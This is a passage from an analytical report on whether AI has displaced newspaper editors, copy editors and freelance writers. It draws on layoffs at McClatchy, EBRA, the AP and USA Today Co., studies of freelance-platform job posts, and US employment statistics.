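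A plan of this size probably took more than two months to prepare, so executives may well have had it in mind when they chose whom to lay off. If so, AI played a role in the cuts that a comparison of tasks would miss. A camping website can compete for the money that paid a city hall reporter's salary without doing the reporter's work. Economists' task models describe firms giving a worker's task to a machine, whereas McClatchy seems to be moving from a product that needs many reporters to one that needs few.

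Mills Rodrigo cites an estimate that AI-generated material made up as much as 20% of the articles on the websites of the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. The estimate comes from Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text. Nieman Lab, which reported it, warned that such tools are imprecise.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used the detector Pangram to check 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. They judged about 9% to be partly or fully AI-generated, with higher shares at small local outlets and within certain ownership groups. McClatchy's figure looks about twice as high, but it is an upper estimate made with different software about a year later.

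Even an accurate share would not show that AI had replaced anyone. Suppose a paper publishes 90 human-written articles and 10 AI-generated ones a week. If it dismisses reporters and the human total drops to 40, the AI share doubles to 20% although the paper still publishes 10 AI-generated articles. To tell whether AI replaced reporters or output shrank, one would need the numbers of human and AI articles before and after the layoffs, which McClatchy has not published.

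### EBRA, the Associated Press and USA Today Co.

EBRA, which belongs to the bank Crédit Mutuel, publishes nine regional newspapers in eastern France. On 22 June 2026 it announced a plan for up to 400 voluntary departures and promised to force nobody out. Boursorama's *Plan de départs volontaires au sein du groupe de presse EBRA* (2026) gives falling sales as the background. On 9 October staff at all nine papers went on strike against the job cuts and the growing use of AI in their newsrooms. Boursorama's *Presse* (2026) calls the strike unprecedented, and some 67% of staff apparently took part.

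The strikers linked AI with the job cuts, but that does not show whether AI led to the cuts or the cuts led to more use of AI. In a voluntary departure plan, managers can decide which posts qualify, but who leaves depends on who volunteers. The people who leave may therefore not be those whose tasks AI can do, and EBRA may use more AI to fill the gaps they leave. Public reports do not yet show which jobs have gone or how the newspapers have changed.

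The AP's cuts had more to do with losing newspaper customers than with AI. In April 2026 it offered buyouts to more than 120 US journalists, by the union's count, and aimed to reduce its global staff by less than 5%. *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the AP's revenue from newspapers had fallen by 25% in four years. Big newspaper companies used to provide most of its income and now provide 10%. Gannett and McClatchy dropped the service in 2024, and a third chain, Lee Enterprises, wants to leave its contract early.

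AI companies have become good customers of the AP, which licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and supplies news to Google's Gemini chatbot. Its revenue from technology companies has tripled in four years. It has also doubled its number of US video journalists since 2022. The union accused the AP of flirting with AI and of ignoring a request to bargain over the technology. The AP does use AI for routine items like company earnings reports and sports box scores, but its buyout offer to more than 120 journalists covers far more than that work.

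In its later cuts, the AP replaced workers with other workers rather than with AI. Over the summer it moved 19 video producer jobs from the United States to India, according to the union, and told another ten photo editors that they would lose their jobs. Executive editor Julie Pace told staff in an email that a new hub in India would enlarge the production staff. Newspaper chains had earlier moved editing into shared hubs in a similar way. The move to India suggests that in 2026 the AP still found people in a cheaper country more useful than software for at least some specialist editing.

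USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, cut jobs in early September and refused to say how many. A spokesperson cited changes in audiences and markets and "advances in technology", which could mean AI or something else. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the company had been using AI since 2025 to create content for several of its local sites near Boston. Without knowing which jobs were cut, nobody outside the company can say whether the cuts are connected to that use of AI.

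| Publisher | Reason given | AI in use before the cuts | Did AI do the leavers' tasks? | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infopro Digital | Technological change, falling print runs | Yes, but the editing tool was still in testing | Some of them, such as spelling and rewriting | A court suspended eight of the 19 cuts |
| McClatchy | Too little interest from subscribers | Yes, from March 2026 | Mostly not, with a possible exception for audience staff | Fewer local beats, new sites with AI-generated articles |
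| EBRA | Falling sales | Yes, to an unknown extent | Unknown | Too early to tell |
| Associated Press | Falling revenue from newspapers | Yes, for routine items | Little sign of it | More video, some of it produced in India |
| USA Today Co. | Audiences, markets, technology | Yes, on some local sites | Unknown | Unknown |

Infopro Digital's 19 posts, McClatchy's 90, EBRA's 400 and the AP's 120 offers come to about 630 jobs cut or put at risk. Employers said that AI would do the work in only 19 of these, or 3%. That is the share with direct evidence that AI replaced someone. AI's true share could be different, because the EBRA and AP figures are upper limits on departures, four publishers are not a representative sample, and some employers have reasons to keep quiet about AI.

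### AI as the cause

AI could have led to job cuts without being able to do a reporter's whole job, because it may have changed how much an extra reporter is worth to the company. If the content scaling agent can turn one story into five more, and some of these attract as many readers as the original, a manager may conclude that three reporters with the tool can fill the site as well as six without it. McClatchy's executives had good reason to think this way, since four of April's five top articles came from the tool. They also added the use of AI to job descriptions and performance reviews, and warned reluctant journalists that their jobs were at stake. Within six months of introducing the tool, they had laid off more than 90 people.

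The company's own figures weaken this argument, because visits fell by 39% despite the extra articles. Farmer's memo gave subscribers' lack of interest as the reason for the layoffs, and rewritten articles that attract passing readers from search are unlikely to win many subscribers. Keierleber told What's New in Publishing that the AI stories brought cheap clicks but might not build loyalty. The tool may still have made managers more confident about cutting staff.

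### AI as a pretext

Ernie Smith made the opposite case in *The Scapegoat* in April 2026, five months before the layoffs. He argued that McClatchy could have hired interns to repackage its stories, or taken away reporters' right to remove their bylines, without AI. In his view, AI made such choices look more acceptable and drew attention away from the people making them. He predicted that employers would use it to push through other changes, including layoffs.

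This argument has some historical support. Publishers were already closing copy desks when software could do only a small part of the job, so their reasons for cutting editors predate the tools that might replace them. A publisher that would have cut the same jobs anyway can now present the decision as modernisation. Infopro Digital's plan fits this account quite well, given its cost target.

The idea that employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs fits McClatchy less well, because Farmer's memo blamed readers' lack of interest and the anonymous source denied that AI played any part. McClatchy's unions suspect roughly the reverse of what Smith described, that the company is replacing journalists' work with AI while giving other reasons. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee, has a contract that says introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. She is quoted in Columbia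 Journalism Review as saying that the word "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room.

### AI as a competitor for readers

Editors can also lose their jobs because of AI at publishers that never use it. Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary above the links, and chatbots answer questions that people used to type into a search engine. Readers who get what they need from these answers don't visit a newspaper's site, so they don't see its advertisements or subscription offers. The newspaper's income falls, and it cuts staff.

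According to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*, McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff in the late spring that traffic to the company's sites had fallen by 40%. He blamed half of the fall on people using AI answer engines instead of Google, and the other half on Google's own summaries. Hunter is not neutral, since McClatchy is suing Google's parent company over the online advertising market, and his even split looks more like a guess than a measurement. Google says its AI features prominently show relevant links to other sites. Still, a fall of about 40% in a year is much steeper than the long decline of newspapers would suggest, and it happened while AI answers were spreading.

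Lost search traffic also explains which jobs went. Managers replacing people with software would start with the tasks that software does well. A company that has lost income has to cut wherever it can, and reporters are usually the largest group in a newsroom. McClatchy cut investigative reporters and photographers, whose work AI does badly, so lost income explains most of the September layoffs better than automation does. How much of that income was lost because of AI is unknown. American newspapers have been shrinking for two decades, and McClatchy also had debts to pay.

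Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether one includes other companies' AI or only the publisher's own. McClatchy's software did not take over the Tacoma reporter's tasks. But when a Google summary tells readers what they wanted to know about a council vote, it does part of what the newspaper did for them, even though it depends on somebody's reporting. The distinction matters a great deal for copy editors. An editor threatened by automation can move towards tasks that AI does badly, such as legal checks, but this gives no protection if the newspaper can no longer afford editors.

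AI's effect on web traffic could explain job cuts at the AP only indirectly. The AP's newspaper customers may be leaving partly because AI has reduced their traffic, but Gannett and McClatchy cancelled in 2024, when Google's AI summaries were only beginning to appear. The AP has also gained so much business from AI companies that the technology may have saved some jobs there.

### Publishers that added AI without replacing anyone

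Some uses of AI give a publisher little reason to dismiss editors. Bloomberg and The Washington Post use it to write summaries that accompany their news stories, and Straight Arrow uses it for features that compare how different outlets covered the same news, with editors reviewing the results. Many newsrooms would never have paid a person to produce this material for every story, so AI adds to their output and, if anything, gives editors more to check. Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to do most of the writing for some reporters, but says it aims to give them more time for reporting.

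Publishers like these may still cut staff, but the examples show that these uses of AI need not be the reason. Jobs may still be at risk after a publisher has introduced AI without layoffs. By late spring of 2026, McClatchy had adopted AI and hired more reporters, but its layoffs came about four months later.

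## Have freelance writers and editors lost work to AI?

Freelance writers began losing work to AI within months of ChatGPT's release. The evidence on freelance editors and proofreaders is thinner and mixed. AI's effect on jobs is easier to measure on online freelance marketplaces than at newspaper chains, where debt and falling sales also lead to job cuts. On a marketplace, researchers can count jobs before and after ChatGPT's release and compare the change with that for work AI could not yet do.

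### Short jobs that clients can simply stop posting

On platforms such as Upwork, Freelancer.com and Fiverr, clients post jobs, such as proofreading a brochure, and freelancers send proposals with a price. Many jobs take only days, so a client who decides to use ChatGPT can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. A publisher with staff copy editors has to wait for them to leave or go through redundancy procedures, which at Infopro Digital ended in court. *AI and Jobs* (2023) therefore expected the effects of AI to appear first on freelance markets. The platforms also keep a dated record of every post, with its description and often its budget.

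These records don't cover everyone. Book and magazine publishers often hire freelance copy editors directly, and none of the studies below includes that work.

### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Clients post more or fewer jobs for many reasons, including the state of the economy, so a fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would prove little by itself. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which measures how much jobs exposed to AI changed after the release and subtracts how much other jobs changed over the same period.

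In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3 million posts on an unnamed freelance platform. They sorted the posts into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. With help from GPT-4o, they labelled 12 groups, mostly in writing and translation, "substitutable", meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the job about as well without an expert's help. They labelled another 59 "complementary", because the job still needed an expert but AI could at least halve the time. The remaining 45, including much graphic design, were the comparison group.

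After the release, the logarithm of weekly posts rose by 0.16 in the comparison groups and fell by 0.12 in the substitutable ones:

effect = −0.12 − 0.16 = −0.28

Clients posted 24% fewer substitutable jobs than they would have if demand had kept pace with the comparison groups (e^−0.28 ≈ 0.76). The actual fall was about 11% (e^−0.12 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues report a 7% fall, but they added percentages that should be multiplied.

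The fall was steepest, at about 25%, for jobs of up to three weeks. The estimates for longer jobs were 13% or less, too small to distinguish from chance. Complementary jobs showed no clear change overall, although posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

### Two more studies of the first months

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, compared with jobs that need more manual work. Their 2024 working paper of the same name used 1.39 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Compared with posts for data entry, audio and video services, posts fell by 30% for writing, which includes editing and proofreading, by 21% for software and web development, and by 10% for engineering. Posts also fell more in fields where people had searched Google more for ChatGPT together with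 the name of the work, such as "ChatGPT writing".

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed 79,322 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared those who offered writing, copy editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. The writers and editors' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. Freelancers who offered design and image editing had almost identical losses after image generators came out in 2022. Those losses came at a different time and to different people, so the writers' losses are less likely to be a coincidence.

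| Study | Exposed jobs | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writing, copy editing, proofreading | Less affected occupations | 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings per freelancer |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, audio, video | 21% fewer posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | 12 groups, mostly writing and translation | 45 groups, including much graphic design | 24% fewer posts |

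The 2% fall in jobs and the 21% fall in posts measure different things. Hui and colleagues could see only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so the 2% leaves out writers who had given up and closed their accounts. It also comes from a mathematical scale that can include months in which a freelancer starts no job, and small numbers on that scale don't convert directly into percentages. A result that is easier to interpret is that a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level.

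### What could mislead the comparison

Difference-in-differences works only if the exposed jobs and the comparison jobs would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two followed the same trend before its release. Demirci and colleagues dropped social media marketing, among other fields, because it failed this check. Teutloff and colleagues also ran a placebo test, treating 30 May 2022 as ChatGPT's release date and using only data from before the real release. The test found no effect, as it should.

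AI may also have affected the comparison jobs. ChatGPT can do some data entry, and if it reduced demand for that work, the gap measured by Demirci and colleagues would be too small. But clients who saved money on writing may have spent it on design or video. Part of the 17% rise in Teutloff and colleagues' comparison groups would then be due to ChatGPT, and the 24% estimate would be too high. The 11% fall in actual posts doesn't depend on the comparison, but it could have other causes.

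Something other than AI may also have affected the exposed jobs at the same time. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found a gap in ordinary job adverts that would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT in a simple before-and-after comparison. The gap disappeared once they accounted for how much of the work people could do remotely. This problem is smaller on freelance platforms, where nearly all the work is remote.

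Finally, as more clients draft their job posts with AI, the number of posts can hold up while the number of hires falls. In an experiment on an online labour market, reported in *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) offered employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 20% more likely to post the job, but those who posted were 18% less likely to hire anyone, so the overall chance of a hire barely changed (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98).

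### Editing and proofreading by themselves

Most of these results combine editors with writers, but Teutloff and colleagues separate some of the groups. They found that job posts for "about us" pages fell by 59% against the comparison and those for blog writing by 20%, but posts for editing showed no significant fall. They suggest this is because editing needs a feel for the nuances of language. Another possible reason is that AI gives clients more text to edit. Estimates for single groups are noisy, though, and the researchers advise caution with them.

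*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) scores the tasks of Kenyan freelancers by their exposure to AI, and its ratings suggest that proofreading is exposed. It rates proofreading as needing little context and almost no social interaction, with plenty of data for AI to learn from. These scores don't measure how many jobs have been lost.

The newest platform data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. By the first half of 2026, their share of all posts had fallen another 0.57 percentage points to 1.27%, a drop of almost a third in one year.

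Editing and proofreading is a separate category on Upwork, and it is not among the 15 largest gains or the 15 largest losses in the report, so its share of posts can't have fallen by more than about 0.09 points. A drop of that size could still be large for a small category, since professional and business writing lost a fifth of its share when it fell by only 0.10 points. The report is descriptive, and its publishers, which sell the chatbot and run the marketplace, would benefit if readers concluded that AI and freelancers complement each other.

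The only recent public count of editing jobs seems to come from GigRadar (2026), a company whose blog advises freelancers on winning Upwork jobs. It reports 1,488 editing and proofreading jobs in April 2026, up 12.6% since February, while content writing jobs fell by 14.1%. Two months is too short a period to show a trend, but the contrast between the two fields fits Teutloff and colleagues' result from 2023.

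Mediabistro cites a February 2026 study by Ramp, a corporate card provider. The study found that more than half of the businesses that spent money on freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. The platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. Some of these businesses would have stopped anyway, or may now pay the same freelancers directly. The figures also cover all kinds of freelance work, not only writing and editing.

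### When every proposal is well written

AI also changed how clients choose among freelancers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a bid of $30 to $250. Before language models spread, a proposal clearly tailored to the job improved a coder's chances about as much as cutting the bid by $26. Coders who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Once language models were common, a tailored proposal improved a coder's chances much less and no longer predicted success.

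To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data, then removed written proposals from the model. In this simulated market for coders, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able coders tended to charge more, and without a convincing proposal they couldn't show that they were worth it. The problem may be worse for copy editors, because a well-written, error-free proposal used to be a sample of their work.

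Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found from Upwork contracts that clients now give less weight to freelancers' skills and experience and more to price in the job categories most exposed to AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the advantage of a stronger profile had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, and cheaper workers won 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed work. Siddiq and Zhang can't fully rule out that the change came from clients posting different jobs. Hui and colleagues also found that good ratings and long experience did not protect freelancers, and that top freelancers may even have lost more than others.

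### Lower prices and work correcting AI text

Teutloff and colleagues found that the number of applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22% relative to the comparison group, mainly because there were fewer jobs. The evidence on pay is mixed, although more competition should push it down. Demirci and colleagues report that the remaining jobs in the exposed fields were more complex and better paid. As with American proofreaders, though, average pay may have risen only because the lowest-paid jobs disappeared. Teutloff and colleagues estimated that budgets fell by 12%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance.

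Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 did both. Most of those who saw replacement expected it to affect other people, such as beginners or those in other fields, and thought they could stay safe by using AI and learning new skills. One man moved from graphic design to academic writing because AI could do basic design tasks in two minutes, though the platform studies suggest that writing was at least as exposed.

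Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the price of the work drops. Israt Jahan, who works in search engine optimisation and social media, said that clients offered her less because "I can do this with AI, too". Clients can lower the price this way without using AI themselves. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and only nine worked in marketing or writing, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this is.

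A freelance editor who uses AI to charge less could, in theory, win enough new customers to stay busy, but only if clients still hire an editor. Clients can instead save money by using a chatbot themselves.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports from interviews that some clients write a first draft with AI, notice that it sounds like a machine, and hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal gives no rates, and nobody seems to have measured the pay difference for editors. Chin and colleagues found that posted hourly rates for AI-related jobs were about 1.5% higher than for other jobs in the same category and month, but the AI-related jobs include building chatbots and producing videos as well as improving AI text. GigRadar puts the median budget for a fixed-price proofreading job at $75 and the typical hourly rate at $10 to $20, without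 separating human-written from AI-written text. There is at least some demand for checking, since Upwork (2025) listed fact-checking among its ten most wanted AI-related skills in August 2025.

### Do the results carry over to salaried staff?

Rajpal argues that employees will lose work to AI too, but later than freelancers, because contracts and labour law slow publishers down. Staff and freelance copy editors correct the same kinds of errors, and a model that is good enough for a client's brochure may be good enough for a publisher's newsletter.

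Hui and colleagues warn against applying their numbers beyond freelance work. A freelance job is often a single task that a client can give entirely to a machine, whereas a staff copy editor corrects a story, checks a name with the reporter, and writes the headline. Teutloff and colleagues' results support this, since the clear losses were in jobs of three weeks or less. Publishers also have less room for error than some clients, since a newspaper can be sued over a bad sentence, while a shop owner can accept a mediocre product description.

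Freelancers' losses may even mean more work for employees, because someone still has to give the text to the chatbot and check the answer, and in a company that person is usually on staff. Teutloff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why clients of complementary jobs now look for fewer beginners. They suggest that a firm's own junior staff can do more with AI, so the firm needs less outside help.

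How far the results apply to salaried jobs therefore depends on how the work is organised. Copy editors in a newspaper chain's shared hub, who receive finished stories from newsrooms they may never visit, do work that closely resembles a series of short freelance orders. An editor who sits beside the reporters and knows the local councillors is much harder to replace with a chatbot.

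## Do employment figures show that salaried editors are being displaced?

Salaried editors, unlike freelancers, appear in detailed government statistics. In the United States their number fell by about 4% in the year to May 2025. Sampling error alone could account for the drop, and newspapers were losing editors long before ChatGPT. The newest counts also predate the tools at Infopro Digital and McClatchy. The figures are therefore too coarse to show whether AI is displacing editors.

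### Editors, proofreaders and reporters in the official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about the jobs on their payrolls, which leaves out the self-employed. It counts proofreaders separately from editors and excludes anyone whose main duty is editing copy from the proofreader count. Employers may not separate the two as clearly, since Wagedex's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary*, a page that republishes the Bureau's data, lists "copy editor" among the job titles for proofreaders.

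The table gives two consecutive counts for each occupation. Several of these counts come from sites that republish the survey, including *Editors salary*, Wagedex's *Editor Salary* and, for reporters, *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*.

| Occupation | Salaried jobs | One year later | Change | Median pay, May 2025 | Ten-year projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 95,480 (May 2024) | 91,690 | −4% | $77,920 | −1% by 2035 |
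| Proofreaders and copy markers | 5,160 (May 2024) | 4,580 | −11% | $51,120 | −0.6% by 2034 |
| Reporters, journalists and news analysts | 45,020 (May 2023) | 41,550 | −8% | $62,200 | −4% by 2034 |

All three occupations shrank, but each count is an estimate from a sample. The Bureau publishes a relative standard error, the typical sampling error as a percentage of the count. It was 2.2% for reporters and 4.6% for proofreaders in 2023, and 2.1% for editors in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. If the errors in two counts are independent, a 95% margin for the change between them is

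1.96 × √2 × relative standard error,

or about 6 percentage points for editors and reporters and 13 for proofreaders. Only the reporters' fall is larger than its margin. Each count also draws on three years of survey responses, so a sudden drop in jobs shows up slowly.

Long-term figures don't reveal much about copy editors. The Bureau counted 96,270 editors in May 2005, almost the same number as in May 2024, although American newspapers shed copy editors quickly during those years. The occupation is too broad for its total to show this loss. The Bureau reports that only 12% of editors work for newspaper publishers, compared with 17% in professional, scientific and technical services.

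Editing jobs have fallen faster at newspapers than overall. Newspapers employed 14,670 editors in May 2023, nearly as many as reporters. If they held 12% of the 105,000 editing jobs in 2025, they employed about 12,600, a fall of roughly 7% a year. This rate is a rough estimate because the two figures come from data sets compiled in different ways, but it is no faster than the 10% a year at which newspapers lost copy editors between 2012 and 2015.

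The Census Bureau's household survey, which includes the self-employed, shows a similar pattern. According to Data USA, a site that presents the survey's results, there were about 132,000 editors in 2022 and about 120,000 in 2024. The number fell by 4.3% between 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, and by 4.4% between 2023 and 2024. These rates are nearly the same, but each has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a modest acceleration.

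### Proofreaders and pay

Salaried proofreading has been declining for much longer. The number of salaried proofreaders fell from 27,800 in 2000 to 11,270 in May 2011, 5,490 in 2023 and 4,580 in May 2025. The occupation shrank by about 8% a year from 2000 to 2011, 6% from 2011 to 2023 and 9% from 2023 to 2025. Such a fast decline leaves few jobs for AI to remove and makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

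The payroll count also omits the many proofreaders who are self-employed, so it cannot show whether they are losing work to chatbots. The Bureau's 2024–34 projections, which include the self-employed, start from 12,000 proofreading jobs, more than twice the salaried number for the same year. The household survey estimated 9,413 proofreaders in 2022 and 9,397 in 2024, which is almost no change, but each figure has a margin of error of around 25%.

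Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that if AI took over editors' easy tasks, the number of jobs would fall and pay would rise. Median pay for editors rose by 3.5% in the year to May 2025, compared with 3.0% for all occupations. The difference is small, and losing newspaper jobs tends to push the median up even if no one gets a raise, because newspaper editors earn a median of $62,600, well below the figure for all editors.

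### What the official projections assume

The Bureau expects 103,800 editing jobs in 2035, down 1% from 2025. A year earlier it had projected growth of 1%, from 115,800 jobs in 2024 to 116,500 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine. The estimate of current jobs used as the starting point fell by 10,800, or 9%, between the two editions, almost ten times the loss that the Bureau now expects over a decade. Salaried jobs account for about a third of that fall. The rest must reflect the self-employed, revisions or other differences between the editions, so the fall doesn't measure one year's job losses.

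The Bureau attributes the projected decline in editing jobs to the shrinking of print newspapers and magazines, and the decline in reporting jobs to lost advertising and consolidation among news companies. In its list of factors behind the 2024–34 projections, it says that AI tools will reduce the need for technical writers, but the list has no entry for editors or reporters. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau acknowledged that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media.

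The Bureau assumes in these projections that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. Models' scores on GDPval rose quickly between September 2025 and April 2026, so the projected loss of 1% offers editors little reassurance.

Alongside the projections, the Bureau published AI exposure categories for every occupation it covers. According to its guide, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, each category is based partly on judgments of what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. The underlying scores also treat tasks as independent, the assumption that Gans and Goldfarb criticise.

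Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI, which together had about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople had the largest losses. The one-percentage-point gap equals about 100,000 jobs, though some of these occupations may have been shrinking for other reasons.

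### Job adverts at 30 newspaper publishers

Job adverts reflect the decisions of individual publishers more directly. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, collected the monthly postings of 30 newspaper publishers from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. They divided the postings into editorial roles, such as writers, editors, content specialists and technical writers, and all other roles, and compared how the two groups changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

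Hiring fell for both editorial and other roles after a post-pandemic boom, but editorial postings fell more gradually. After accounting for differences between publishers and between months, Zhao and Berman estimate that editorial roles gained 7.6 postings relative to other roles, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 12.3. They conclude that publishers did not respond to AI by cutting newsroom hiring more than other hiring.

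The 7.6 is a relative gain and does not show that editorial jobs grew. Suppose a publisher advertises 10 editorial and 40 other jobs a month, and both numbers fall by a quarter. Editorial adverts drop by 2.5 and the others by 10, so the method gives editorial jobs a relative gain of 7.5, even though the publisher cut both groups by the same proportion. The editorial share of all postings avoids this problem. Zhao and Berman found that this share did not fall and rose in some periods, which better supports their conclusion.

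Even the share is a limited test of displacement. The comparison group includes jobs that AI may also affect, such as customer service and advertising sales. If publishers cut those jobs more, editorial jobs would look safe by comparison. The editorial group also combines writers and editors, so a publisher that advertised for three more writers and three fewer copy editors would show no change.

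Job adverts also record vacancies, not job losses among existing staff. Infopro Digital's refusal to fill 16 journalists' posts in 2024 would have reduced its postings, but McClatchy's September layoffs would not have appeared in postings. Zhao and Berman ended their study period in May 2024, when Google introduced its AI summaries, to keep the effect of those summaries out of their data. That was almost two years before McClatchy introduced its content scaling agent.

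Zhao and Berman also found no sign that publishers used AI to produce more text. The number of article and section elements on their web pages fell by about 31% compared with large retailers' sites, a result just short of statistical significance. The study provides no evidence that by 2024 large publishers were moving toward the 82% increase in articles needed to keep all ten editors busy in the earlier example.

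### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of job losses in the wider economy concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. The August 2026 revision of their study found a 19% gap in employment for 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Tucker (2026) compared detailed groups of industries within states and found a 12.4% decline among 22-to-24-year-olds.

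Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Meng and Chen point out that the 19% gap shrinks after adjustment for education, and that part of it opened before generative AI. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the 12.4% to monetary policy, since higher interest rates discourage hiring. Young workers in the same kinds of jobs had similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in February 2026 that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others on their measure, and that the decline became statistically visible in 2024 once they adjusted for differences between firms. That timing fits AI adoption, which had begun at many companies by then, better than it fits the first interest rate rises in 2022.

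Humlum and Vestergaard reached a very different result in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Employment among young Danes has also fallen in exposed jobs, but in later work Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should have been larger in those workplaces.

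The two results are compatible if employers first stop hiring beginners and leave existing staff alone. That possibility matters for editing because turnover is steady. The Bureau projects 7,900 openings a year, all to replace editors who leave the occupation. If employers filled only half of these openings, the number of editors would fall by almost 4% a year without any dismissals. A study of existing employees' pay and hours would not detect this decline, because the people affected would mostly be applicants who weren't hired.

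### Fewer jobs or different jobs?

Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) tried to separate the two responses using 9.4 million American job adverts, sampled from 188 million posted between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks in each advert and assess whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time those tasks take. Each advert therefore had its own exposure score, whereas most studies give one fixed score to a whole occupation.

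The average score can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs (reallocation) or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise (redesign). If s is each type of job's share of adverts and e its average exposure, the change in average exposure is

Σ (Δs × e) + Σ (s × Δe) + Σ (Δs × Δe),

where s and e are the starting values, Δ means the change since then, and Σ adds up all types of job. The three terms are reallocation, redesign and an interaction between them.

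For example, a publisher might at first advertise equal numbers of copy editing jobs, with an exposure of 0.8, and reporting jobs, with an exposure of 0.4. If later only 30% of its adverts are for copy editors, and those jobs involve more fact-checking and less correction, so that their exposure falls to 0.6, average exposure drops from 0.60 to 0.46. The shift towards reporting jobs (reallocation) contributes −0.08, and the change in copy editing tasks (redesign) contributes −0.10. The interaction adds back 0.04 because the redesigned jobs also make up a smaller share of adverts.

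In the observed data, exposure to AI was falling by 2023. From the third quarter of that year, reallocation (employers advertising different jobs) accounted for 52% of the decline, redesign (employers rewriting the jobs they kept) for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Reallocation accounted for about 71% of the decline among senior jobs, while junior jobs changed through a more mixed combination of reallocation and redesign.

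Wang and colleagues don't establish that AI caused either change. Employers cut back on many kinds of hiring in 2023, and average exposure had already risen and begun to fall in 2022, largely before ChatGPT. But their method can detect changes in the work of people who keep their jobs, which head counts miss. A head count at Infopro Digital would record 14 lost jobs, but the five edition heads would probably still count as editors in any national statistic, even though they would mostly be supervising a machine's work.

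### How large a loss could go unseen?

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear fall in employment. Meng and Chen asked how large a fall these studies could have missed, starting from surveys of how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

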